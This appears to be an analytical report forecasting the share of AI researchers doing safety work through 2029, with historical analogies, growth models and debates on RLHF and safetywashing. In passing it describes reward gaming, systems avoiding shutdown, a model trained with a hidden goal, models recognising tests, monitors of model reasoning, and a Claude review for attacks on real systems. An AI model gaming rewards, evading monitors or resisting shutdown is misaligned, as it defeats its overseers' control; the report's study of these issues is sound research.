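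Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports that most scientists stay close to their first subject, and that those who leave tend to move gradually, usually keeping some of their old topics in their new work. If AI researchers behave the same way, most of those who move to safety by choice will get there through projects that are partly about capabilities, and a count by main aim will miss them for a while.

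### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases. Only Microsoft's figure measures working time, and in the biodefence and antibiotics cases only the direction of movement is clear.

| Case | Who moved | Time taken | Main cause | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Every Windows engineer | Weeks | Employer's order | People returned after about two months; new procedures stayed |
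| COVID-19, all science | 7% of authors; 3.7% of papers | 19 months | Pandemic and new money | Unclear: the count ends in August 2021 |
| COVID-19, clinical medicine | 18% of established authors | 19 months | Pandemic and relevant skills | Unclear, for the same reason |
| H1N1 influenza | 13,983 established authors at the peak | Two years | Pandemic | Numbers fell after 2011 |
| Deep learning | Nearly all ImageNet entrants | Two years | Better results | Yes |
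| US biodefence | Many microbiology laboratories | About two to four years | New money after an attack | For as long as funding stayed high |
| Targeted NIH grants | Winners, by a modest distance | One grant | New money | Faded after four to five years |
| Antibiotics | Companies and researchers left | Decades | Poor sales | The decline lasted |

In these cases, more than half of a group changed subject within three years only when an employer ordered it or a new method was clearly better than the old one. In an emergency, up to 18% of researchers across clinical medicine changed subject voluntarily, and up to 37% did in emergency and critical care, the specialty with the highest rate. These figures count a single publication on the new subject as a change, and a stricter definition would lower them.

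Five features help to explain the differences.

| Case | Visible emergency | New money | Transferable skills | Employer command | Pay in the old work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, internal | Yes, after training | Yes | The same |
| COVID-19 | Yes, everywhere | Yes | Yes in medicine | Rarely | The same, but much of the work had stopped |
| Deep learning | No | Yes, once it worked | Yes | Rarely at first | Soon lower than in the new work |
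| US biodefence | Yes | Yes, a great deal | Yes for microbiologists | No | Grants became harder to win |
| Antibiotics | Yes, but slow | Too little | Yes, in both directions | Companies closed programmes | Other drugs were more profitable |
| AI safety | In part | Yes, but modest | Yes for work on language models | Only inside companies | Very high |

The clearest feature in AI safety's favour is that researchers' skills transfer to it. It only partly has a visible emergency, because the break-ins of summer 2026 were real and public but did not close any laboratories or put researchers' families in hospital. By contrast, worms had done considerable damage to Microsoft's customers and reputation by 2002, and the company's response was correspondingly large.

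AI safety also has new money, but the companies that hire capability researchers have far more. In biodefence, the new grants competed with ordinary academic grants, whereas a foundation that wants to attract an AI researcher has to compete with some of the best-paid jobs in the world. This makes AI safety outside the companies look like antibiotic research. It is much less of a problem inside a frontier company, where a researcher can move to a safety team and keep her shares.

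Whether an employer can order researchers to change subject depends just as much on which researchers are counted. A chief executive can do what Microsoft did, and several thousand people might change work within a month. No one can give that order to the researchers who publish at the large AI conferences. They can choose their subjects, as scientists in 2020 could choose whether to write about COVID-19. The Microsoft case is therefore a useful precedent for estimating what share of frontier company staff might move to safety work, but it is close to irrelevant for the share of all AI researchers.

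### Cases that left no record

These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the times a field changed direction, but rarely about the times it might have and didn't. Suppose researchers have heard 100 alarms, and only five led many of them to change subject. If historians write about three of the five successes and one of the 95 failures, someone who looks only at those four cases would conclude that alarms work three times in four, when the true rate is one in 20.

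Antibiotics is the one failure among these cases, and including it doesn't correct the bias toward successes. A better check is to look at groups that were chosen without regard to outcome. Myers included scientists who ignored an NIH competition as well as those who entered it. Hill and co-authors included papers by people who barely moved. Ioannidis and colleagues chose their other diseases because they were important, not because many scientists had moved to them. In all three studies, most researchers stayed near their old subject, and those who moved usually did not go far.

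The same bias affects judgements about how long a change lasts. Deep learning is easy to remember because nearly everyone in AI now uses it. A company that took its engineers off a product for six weeks in 1995, found little and sent them back would have had no reason to announce the move.

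## Forecasts of the safety share over the next few years

No forecaster appears to have published a probability that a given share of AI researchers will work on safety by a given year. Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, both publish estimates of when AI will match people at most kinds of work, but neither seems to have asked how many people will work on making it safe.

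In 2022, McAleese thought the number of technical safety researchers, the numerator of the safety share, could reach 1,000 by the end of the decade. If it keeps growing at the 26% a year implied by his two counts, it will reach 1,000 around the end of 2027.

Another question from 2020 was whether alignment's share of AI research spending would rise by more than half within two years if the AI community learned that a system had deceived its developers and nearly killed people. Even if the answer is yes, the share might rise only from 2% to a little over 3%.

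### When will most AGI researchers agree?

The best-documented related forecast is about researchers' opinions. In July 2020, Ought, a research non-profit, ran a competition based on a forecast by Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Shah predicted when a majority of researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would agree with safety concerns. Entrants tried to change his mind and to predict his final forecast.

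Shah imagined talking every year to 2,000 top AI researchers, the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. He would then answer three questions about each one:

1. Is her work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Does she broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does she agree that at least one of them is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until it is solved?

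The forecast was for the first year in which at least half of the researchers with a yes on the first question also had a yes on the other two. To get a yes on the second question in 2020, a researcher had to understand reward gaming (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), instrumental convergence (when very different goals can all give a system reasons to gather resources or avoid shutdown) and the difficulty of teaching a machine what people value.

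Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first distribution. His median estimate was that roughly human-level reasoning was 20 years away. He expected "warning shots", frightening but survivable failures, a few years before that, and thought concern would then take one to ten years to spread through the field. He thought it could spread quickly because fairness and bias had quickly become mainstream subjects. He therefore estimated that a concerned majority, if one ever formed, would take about 20 years to form. He gave a 25% chance that it never would and a 10% chance that it would form after 2100, which left about 35% for the first 20 years and 30% for the rest of the century.

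After reading the comments, he became less certain. He raised his probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability of "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%.

Jacob Pfau argued for an early date. He went through the 20 most cited AI researchers and guessed that seven of the nine who seemed to qualify would agree. He then noticed that his denominator left out everyone who did not understand the concerns. His corrected guess was between a quarter and a third, still far above what Shah's first distribution implied.

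Ethan Perez argued for a later date. He wrote that reinforcement learning researchers often see systems exploit a badly chosen reward, but those who work on language or vision rarely do. He recognised one person among the 100 most cited language researchers who was probably sympathetic. Shah had not considered this argument and lowered his near-term odds, though he expected safety arguments to adapt as it became clearer which subfields mattered.

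The people Perez thought would be hardest to persuade now see reward gaming in their own work, because developers train language models with reinforcement learning. The break-ins of summer 2026 look like the warning shots Shah had in mind. If they are, majority agreement would come between 2027 and 2036, since he allowed one to ten years for it.

### Agreement is not a change of job

A researcher could meet all three of Shah's conditions and still spend the rest of her career on capabilities. One commenter pointed out that the third condition is easy to meet. Almost any researcher can say that her own project doesn't amount to building superintelligent AGI, so she can agree that safety comes first and still leave safety work for later. Shah replied that by "build" he meant something like finishing the final phase of training, which makes the condition even easier to meet.

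In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted safety to have higher priority, but Shah would not have accepted this as evidence of agreement. When a commenter cited another survey, in which 36% of attendees at AGI workshops expected human-level AI to turn out badly, he objected that people say such things about any very important technology without knowing the specific problems.

For a similar reason, the frontier employees' letter of July 2026 would not satisfy Shah. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi observed that the letter's wording lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The letter asks for the means to slow down later, whereas Shah's third condition rules out building superintelligence until someone has solved the problem.

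Agreement could still affect staffing indirectly. Shah chose his question because he thought companies would bear the extra cost of safer methods only if their senior researchers believed the methods were necessary. Some of those researchers also decide what hundreds of other people work on. A research director who comes to agree can move 50 of her staff to safety work even if she never changes jobs herself.

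### Projecting the share

If safety staff grow at a yearly rate g and all AI researchers at a rate n, a starting share s₀ becomes, after t years,

s = s₀ × ((1 + g) / (1 + n))^t

In a hypothetical field where safety has 5% of researchers and total numbers grow 15% a year, safety staff growing at McAleese's 26% a year would raise the share to about 6.6% after three years (5% × (1.26 / 1.15)³). To reach 20% in that time, safety staff would have to grow about 83% a year.

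The forecast varies widely depending on which sourced figures are used. In the table, n is 24%, the yearly growth in papers at the ten large conferences, which is only a proxy for growth in the number of researchers. The starting figures date from 2025, so t is four years.

| Starting share, 2025 | Assumed growth | Share in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at safety organisations, 1.2% | Staff grow 26% a year | 1.3% |
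| The same | Staff grow 16% a year, McAleese's rate corrected for better searching | 0.9% |
| 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" people, 6% | Staff grow 40% a year, as McAleese's combined total did | Almost 10% |
| Safety papers, 6.4% | The share keeps multiplying by 1.67 a year, its average since 2020 | 49% |
| The same | The share gains 2.4 percentage points a year, as in 2025 | 16% |

The 49% figure shows the risk of extrapolating an exponential curve. The share of safety papers grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2024 but only 1.6 in 2025, so it is no longer following that curve. The annual gain was much steadier, at 2.5 percentage points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025. If that gain continues, the share will pass 10% in 2027 and reach 16% in 2029, which seems a fair projection for papers.

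The share of papers is too high an estimate of the share of people, since many authors of safety papers work mainly on something else. The share of researchers whose main aim is safety probably lies between the 1.2% in the first row and the 6% in the third. A guess of 3% is about half the share of papers. If that ratio holds, 16% of papers in 2029 would mean about 8% of researchers. But if the number of safety researchers is growing only as fast as the staff of safety organisations, their share will still be about 3%.

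### The frontier companies

Growth in total staff is a bigger obstacle to raising the safety share at the frontier companies. OpenAI's headcount grew 78% a year between 2021 and 2025. If a company starts with 5% of its technical staff on safety, grows at that pace and increases its safety staff by 26% a year, the safety share falls to 1.8% in three years. If the company grows 30% a year instead, the share falls to 4.6%.

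Anthropic has a similar problem, even though its recent moves may have brought safety work in the broad sense to about 10% of its technical staff, or 250 people out of 2,500. If its technical staff grew 50% a year, to about 8,400 by the end of 2029, it would need roughly 840 safety staff to stay at 10%, almost 600 more than now. If safety staff grew 26% a year over the same period, there would be 500 of them, or 6% of technical staff.

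A company can keep the share rising by reassigning people every year. If a fraction r of its capability staff moves to safety each year and stays there, and new hires join the two kinds of work in their existing proportions, then

s = 1 − (1 − s₀)(1 − r)^t

Anthropic's second round moved perhaps 140 people to safety work, about 6% of its technical staff. At that rate every year, a company's safety share would rise from 5% to 21% in three years. If half of those who move each year return to their old work, the net rate would be about 3% and the share would reach 13%.

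A 5% safety share is a plausible but rough starting point for the frontier companies as a group. This assumes 10,000 technical staff, including 250 safety staff at Anthropic and 250 elsewhere. The second 250 is five times McAleese's count for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because he left out security staff and people who split their time between safety and other work.

If Anthropic alone kept moving 6% a year to safety work and the other companies held their present share, safety staff would be about 25% of Anthropic's technical staff by the end of 2029 but only 9% of the group's. The group would pass 10% only if at least one other large company did something similar, and none is publicly known to have started.

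### Jobs that the law might create

Regulation could push all the companies towards safety work at once. President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It sets out four layers of oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord adds no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

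Only the first three layers need many technical people. If each of the six companies built a new checking team of 50 and paid for 20 outside auditors, the accord would create 420 posts. The 300 inside the companies would noticeably enlarge their safety staff, but all 420 would be less than 1% of the world's AI researchers. A company could also give the checking role to an existing team, which would add no posts. Audit duties in state legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315, would create similar work and would be harder for a company to drop than voluntary ones.

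In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and control over the general pace of development. Mathur explains that companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step. This would require more assessments than a rule covering only commercial releases, because companies train and use models they never sell.

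Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's, and few people outside the companies understand frontier models well enough to do the job. McAleese found about 100 staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research together, so a sudden legal demand for evaluators would at first mostly move safety researchers from one employer to another. The number of safety researchers would grow only as new people trained for the work or left capability research to do it.

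Zvi Mowshowitz supports these requirements but doubts they will have much force. He thinks a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. He also says that companies that promised outside evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, a weak law could lead companies to hire people to write compliance documents but few additional people to study the models.

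A legal limit on training would matter far more. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability progress so that work on the risks can catch up. Slower training would free up capability researchers, but their employers could move them to new products or to making existing models cheaper to run. A law would affect staffing most if it made permission to train depend on safety results.

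Even that would probably move a smaller share of staff than Microsoft's order to its Windows engineers did in 2002. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Most capability researchers would keep doing capability research under the kind of slowdown he wants.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2029

The table gives the broad safety share in three scenarios. The share starts at 5% of technical staff at the frontier companies and about 3% of researchers in the whole field. Frontier staff are assumed to be a sixth of the field, so a rise of six percentage points in their safety share adds one point to the field's. If the frontier companies grow much faster than the rest of the field, that fraction will rise, and so will their effect on the field's share.

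| Scenario | Main assumptions | Frontier companies | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present growth continues | Companies grow 30% to 78% a year and their safety staff 26%; elsewhere, safety researchers grow somewhere between as slowly as safety organisations and as fast as safety papers | 2–5% | 3–8% |
| Companies keep reassigning staff | A net 3% to 6% of capability staff move to safety every year | 13–21% | 4–11% |
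| Law or an agreed slowdown | 30% of capability staff move once, and between a third and all of them stay | 15–34% | 5–13% |

The 30% in the last row is a guess at what a serious but partial slowdown would involve. Safety work would reach half of technical staff at the frontier companies only if 47% of their capability researchers moved to it and stayed. In the whole field, the safety share stays well below 20% even in the most favourable scenario, because five-sixths of researchers work outside the frontier companies.

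Present growth looks most likely for the field as a whole. For the frontier companies, the second scenario is about as likely as the first, because they have strong reasons, arising from their own models, to keep moving people into safety work, but competition gives them reasons to stop. On that basis, there is about an even chance that at least 10% of technical staff across the frontier companies will be doing safety work, broadly defined, at the end of 2029. The chance of at least 20% is perhaps one in six, and the chance of at least 50% is about one in 50.

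The share of all AI researchers whose main aim is safety has perhaps a one in ten chance of reaching 10% over the next few years and about a one in 50 chance of reaching 20%. It is very unlikely to reach 50%. These odds are judgements, and the starting shares they rely on could easily be wrong by half. A reliable count of safety and capability staff at even two or three companies would improve the forecasts more than a better growth model would.

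## How much progress additional safety researchers would bring

If safety work at the frontier companies grew from 5% of technical staff to 15% while total staff stayed the same, three times as many people would be doing it. They would probably not make three times as much progress. Economists who study research often describe the relationship with a simple formula:

output = k × L^λ

Here L is the number of effective researchers, so someone who gets half as much done as an experienced colleague counts as half a researcher. The constant k stands for everything else that affects research, such as tools and computing power, and λ (lambda) is the returns exponent. Doubling output takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

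*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In this formula the elasticity is λ, so if λ is 0.5, increasing the number of researchers by 1% increases research output by about 0.5%. If the new researchers also bring computing power, output will increase by more than that.

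### Why output may grow more slowly than staff

Some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes." Two teams at rival companies may spend the same six months writing nearly the same test for deception, and the field then gets only one useful test from their combined work.

Other work has to happen in order, so adding researchers for a later step doesn't speed up the earlier one. For example, Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic had to produce a model with a hidden goal before it could test whether ordinary training would remove that goal.

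The exponent could also be above 1, at least in a very small group. Five theorists may have no one who can run a large experiment, and an engineer who joined them would make all their ideas testable. An exponent above 1 is less likely once a group has a few dozen people with different skills.

### Published estimates

Most estimates of λ come from a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

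(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a chess program, and I is the amount of research going into it. The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain is harder than the last. The simpler formula above leaves β out, which is reasonable over a few years but less so over decades.

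*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates of λ and got an average of about 0.2. At that value, tripling the number of researchers raises output by only 25%. Studies that measured research by the number of people doing it, which is the relevant measure here, tended to give higher values. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals may have published some kinds of results more readily than others.

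For software research, *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, assumes a λ of 0.4 to derive one of its settings and 0.14 in another calculation. It also cites an estimate by Erdil and colleagues of about 1.25 for the long-run return to software research. This return is λ divided by β, so it can be above 1 even when λ is well below 1.

Nobody has measured λ for AI safety, and it would be hard to do. Researchers can measure progress in chess programs by how much less computing power they need to play at a given strength, but safety research has no comparable measure. Its input is nearly as hard to define. Safety papers have multiplied much faster than staff at safety organisations, so using papers as the input would give a much lower λ than using staff, even with the same measure of progress.

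These problems arise in better-measured fields too. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no measure of research input predicts progress clearly better than assuming that λ is zero, meaning that research input has no effect on progress. Poor data is a likelier explanation than research being useless. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates of long-run returns come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Some ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help far more at large scale, so the gains these estimates attribute to researchers may have come partly from more chips.

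A λ of 0.5 for safety research is therefore only a convenient middle value. Anything from 0.2 to 1 seems possible.

### Moving ten researchers

Suppose a field has 100 equally productive researchers, five in safety and 95 in capabilities. If ten move from capabilities to safety, the number of safety researchers triples to 15 and the number of capability researchers falls to 85. If output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, then at λ = 0.5 safety output rises by about 73% and capability output falls by about 5%. At λ = 1, safety output rises by 200% and capability output falls by 10.5%.

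The newcomers may be less productive at first. If each gets half as much done as an experienced safety researcher, the ten count as five, L only doubles, and the gain at λ = 0.5 is 41% instead of 73%. The capability side still loses ten fully productive people.

| λ | Safety output if newcomers are fully productive | Safety output if newcomers are half as productive | Capability output |
|---|---|---|---|
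| 0.2 | +25% | +15% | −2% |
| 0.4 | +55% | +32% | −4% |
| 0.5 | +73% | +41% | −5% |
| 1 | +200% | +100% | −10.5% |

At every value of λ, the transfer changes safety work far more than capability work because safety starts out so much smaller. If each side instead began with 50 people, moving ten to safety would raise safety output by about 10% and cut capability output by 11%. At present, therefore, recruiting capability researchers into safety would add a lot of safety research but do little to slow capability research.

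The gain also shrinks as more people move. In the example, a second group of ten would increase the number of safety researchers from 15 to 25 and raise their total output by another 29%.

Anthropic's second round of staff moves is a rough real-world example. On the earlier estimates, it raised the number of people doing safety work, broadly defined, from about 110 to 250, out of 2,500 technical staff. At λ = 0.5, that would eventually increase the company's safety output by about 51% and reduce the output of its other technical staff by 3%. Model training output would probably fall by more than 3%, because the people who moved came from the teams that train and run the models, while "other technical staff" also includes product engineers.

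Risk doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of research. One plausible rule is that each doubling of the total effort spent on a problem removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Suppose the five safety researchers have already worked for four years, which makes 20 person-years. Over the next three years they would bring the total to 35, or to 65 if the ten newcomers joined them at once and were fully productive. Going from 35 to 65 is about 0.9 of a doubling. If a full doubling removes 10% of the remaining risk, tripling the staff for three years removes about 9%. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how a large increase in staff can reduce risk fairly little when much work has already been done.

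### What limits how many people the field can use

Newcomers take up the time of experienced researchers, who are already scarce. If each of the ten newcomers is half as productive as an experienced researcher and takes up a tenth of an experienced colleague's time, the original five lose one person's work and the group has the equivalent of nine experienced researchers. Its output then rises by 34% instead of 41%. If each newcomer is only a quarter as productive and takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, the gain disappears. A capable engineer might stay at that level for a few months, and someone who has never done research for much longer.

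The newcomers also need computing power and access to good models. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by weighting each input by its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If safety research has the same mix, tripling the staff without adding computing power multiplies total effort by 3^(1/3), an increase of 44%. At λ = 0.5, output then rises by only 20%. A lack of computing power limits theorists much less than this, but it limits researchers who need to retrain a large model to test an idea much more. Staff whom a frontier company reassigns already have access to its models, but they still have to compete with the training teams for chips.

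Researchers need well-posed problems too, with some way to tell whether they have succeeded. R-Judge, a benchmark for AI agents, gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each one is unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that its main score rewards a model that answers "unsafe" every time. The score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, constant alarm earns

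F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that flags every record as unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than that, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. An engineer told to raise one of those five scores could do it by making the model flag everything, which would make it useless. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would avoid this problem because it gives such a model only 0.5. But someone who understands what the benchmark is for has to notice the problem before a hundred engineers start working on the score.

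Finally, the work has to suit the researchers who move to safety. Capability researchers face only a small penalty for moving to a closely related subject, and they know R-Judge's kind of fault well from their own benchmarks. But few of them have the training to prove theorems about how a goal-directed system reasons.

### Work that suits extra engineers

Security is probably the area of safety work that can most easily put additional engineers to use. A long list of software flaws, like the one Anthropic has worked through, is easy to divide, because one engineer can repair a login system while another updates a library. Microsoft divided its Windows code among thousands of engineers in the same way. But fixing 90% of the flaws may leave a model's weights little safer than before if a competent attacker can find one of the rest.

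Testing is easy to divide among researchers once the tests exist. When Anthropic reviewed its test runs for signs that Claude had attacked real systems, different reviewers could take different batches. Designing a test is harder to divide, because the designer has to think of a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet and make the situation realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

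Monitoring lies somewhere between the two. More engineers can connect more internal systems to a monitor, speed it up and investigate its alarms. But effort alone can't settle the research question of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is really doing, and the answer may be unwelcome.

Alignment theory looks like the area where additional researchers would help least. A proof often depends on a definition that someone else has yet to find, and few people can judge whether a new definition is any good. The number of conference papers on agent foundations hardly grew between 2020 and 2025, while the rest of safety research grew rapidly. This could be because newcomers can find little useful work in theory, or because few of them wanted to do it.

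If λ were 0.8 for security and 0.2 for theory, doubling the staff would raise output by 74% in security but only 15% in theory. These values are guesses, but they suggest that a company with 100 engineers to move should put most of them on practical work and not expect them to solve the theoretical problems too. If controlling much more capable systems turns out to need new science, as David Robinson argued when he left OpenAI, a company could double its monitoring staff and still lack that science.

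### Do newcomers dilute the field?

Some people who worry about AI doubt that rapid growth is good for the field. They point out that a company with a very hard scientific problem usually gives it to a few of its best people and supports them well, and would not expect to solve it by assigning 10,000 people to it. Alignment has no agreed method yet. Some established researchers complain that they now spend much of their time with people who know little about the subject, and that this has made their working environment worse.

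The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* adds that newcomers end up on easy problems. It attributes this partly to selection, which favours researchers who work on such problems, and partly to individual newcomers drifting towards them. The shift of safety papers towards practical subjects fits this account. But the number of papers on agent foundations did not fall, so at least in that small sample, newcomers seem to have expanded other subjects without driving anyone out of this one.

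*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that a very large number of papers entrenches a field's central ideas instead of replacing them. Scholars in large fields struggle to get published, read and cited unless their work refers to the established ideas. If safety research behaves the same way, ten times as many researchers could produce mostly variations on the methods that were popular when they arrived.

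This may not apply to safety yet. The subjects that Chu and Evans studied averaged more than 370,000 papers each, while the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted only 2,182 safety papers in six years. The pattern may also have little to do with size. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule out the passage of time as the cause. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one, and then grow because of it.

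People who favour growth reply that nobody knows in advance who will have the important idea, so more attempts are better. If each of n researchers independently has a chance p of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each researcher independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9% with five researchers and 14% with 15. Adding ten newcomers who are each only a fifth as likely to succeed as the original five still raises the chance from 4.9% to 6.8%. A single success can cause a jump in software progress. Erdil and colleagues found that the chess program Stockfish made small gains for years, then improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

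The argument fails if newcomers make the established researchers less likely to succeed. Suppose that answering questions and reviewing weak papers halves the original five's chances, from 1% to 0.5% each. The overall chance that someone succeeds then falls to 4.4%, lower than if nobody had joined. The argument is also weaker if everyone tries the same thing, because 15 people pursuing one idea make only one attempt. It makes sense to protect the time of the few people most likely to find something new, and to fund several different approaches. Keeping newcomers out would also exclude engineers who could contribute to security and testing straight away.

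Work on easier alignment problems may also help researchers with harder ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, thinks it is hard to make progress on the harder problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many of his critics think did more for capabilities than for safety.

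### Spillover into capability work

Spillover is the part of safety research that also makes AI systems more capable. It makes moving capability researchers to safety slightly less effective at slowing capabilities, and it means that recruiting safety researchers from outside AI speeds capabilities up. Suppose each safety researcher advances capabilities 30% as much as a capability researcher does. Before any transfer, 95 capability researchers and five safety researchers provide as much capability effort as 96.5 capability researchers. After ten move to safety, the figure is 89.5. At λ = 0.5, capability output falls by 3.7%, instead of 5% with no spillover. If the ten had come from physics instead, capability effort would have risen to 99.5 and capability output by about 1.5%.

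A single method can matter a great deal even when the average is something like 30%. The best-known candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and other safety researchers developed RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards harder methods, such as using AI systems to help people judge work they can't easily judge alone. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

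### The argument over human feedback

In early 2023, Christiano defended the research in *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research*. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. He also expected safety research in general to contribute only a small share of total capability gains, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and adding people to capability research has diminishing returns. If the five safety researchers in the example field switched entirely to capability work, capability output would rise by only 2.6% at λ = 0.5.

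He also thought that avoiding RLHF would cause people to underestimate what their models could do, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt. One commenter replied that it would be even better if everyone then agreed not to rush.

Christiano's main critic in the comments thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and to the fact that the public had missed two years of progress. Once the critic explained that he put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to it. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the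 delay would be more like eight to 16 weeks, because more of the new money went directly towards such systems and because the race drew in less careful companies.

Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the part due to RLHF is smaller. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

The technical evidence did not settle how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better, but commenters pointed out that the two models might also have been trained on different data. As a counterexample, the critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had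 trained it without RLHF and that it was not commercially viable. Another commenter blamed poor training data, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

A different objection is that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claims, then his work achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and is the main effect anyone has in most of science. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived two years early, researchers could study its failures two years sooner, and companies could also sell better chatbots two years sooner. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only afterwards, so the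 head start may have been worth less than he had expected.

Even the critic's figure of eight to 16 weeks is for one of the most successful products ever made. Most safety papers have a far smaller effect. The episode is therefore a good reason to think about commercial uses before publishing a particular method, but not to discourage people from safety work in general.

### Safety scores that follow capability

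A company can also mistake capability progress for safety progress, or knowingly present it as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that best separated the models, which gave each model a single capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Finally, they checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks.

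The correlation used here is a rank correlation, which is 100% if the models come in the same order on both measures, about zero if the orders are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
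| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company that trains a larger model can expect better scores on the first three without doing any safety research. A researcher hired to raise a model's TruthfulQA score who does it by making the model generally smarter is doing capability work labeled as safety work.

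The correlations show that capability and certain safety scores rise together across models, but they don't measure spillover, because the scores would rise together even if no safety researcher had ever improved a model's capabilities. They also don't show that work on a highly correlated benchmark is worthless. Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across language models is 95.5%, but it may still show which of two ways of training the same model gives better-calibrated answers.

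Wang and colleagues re-examined the question in 2026 using benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on which of its scores is used. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated at 0.16.

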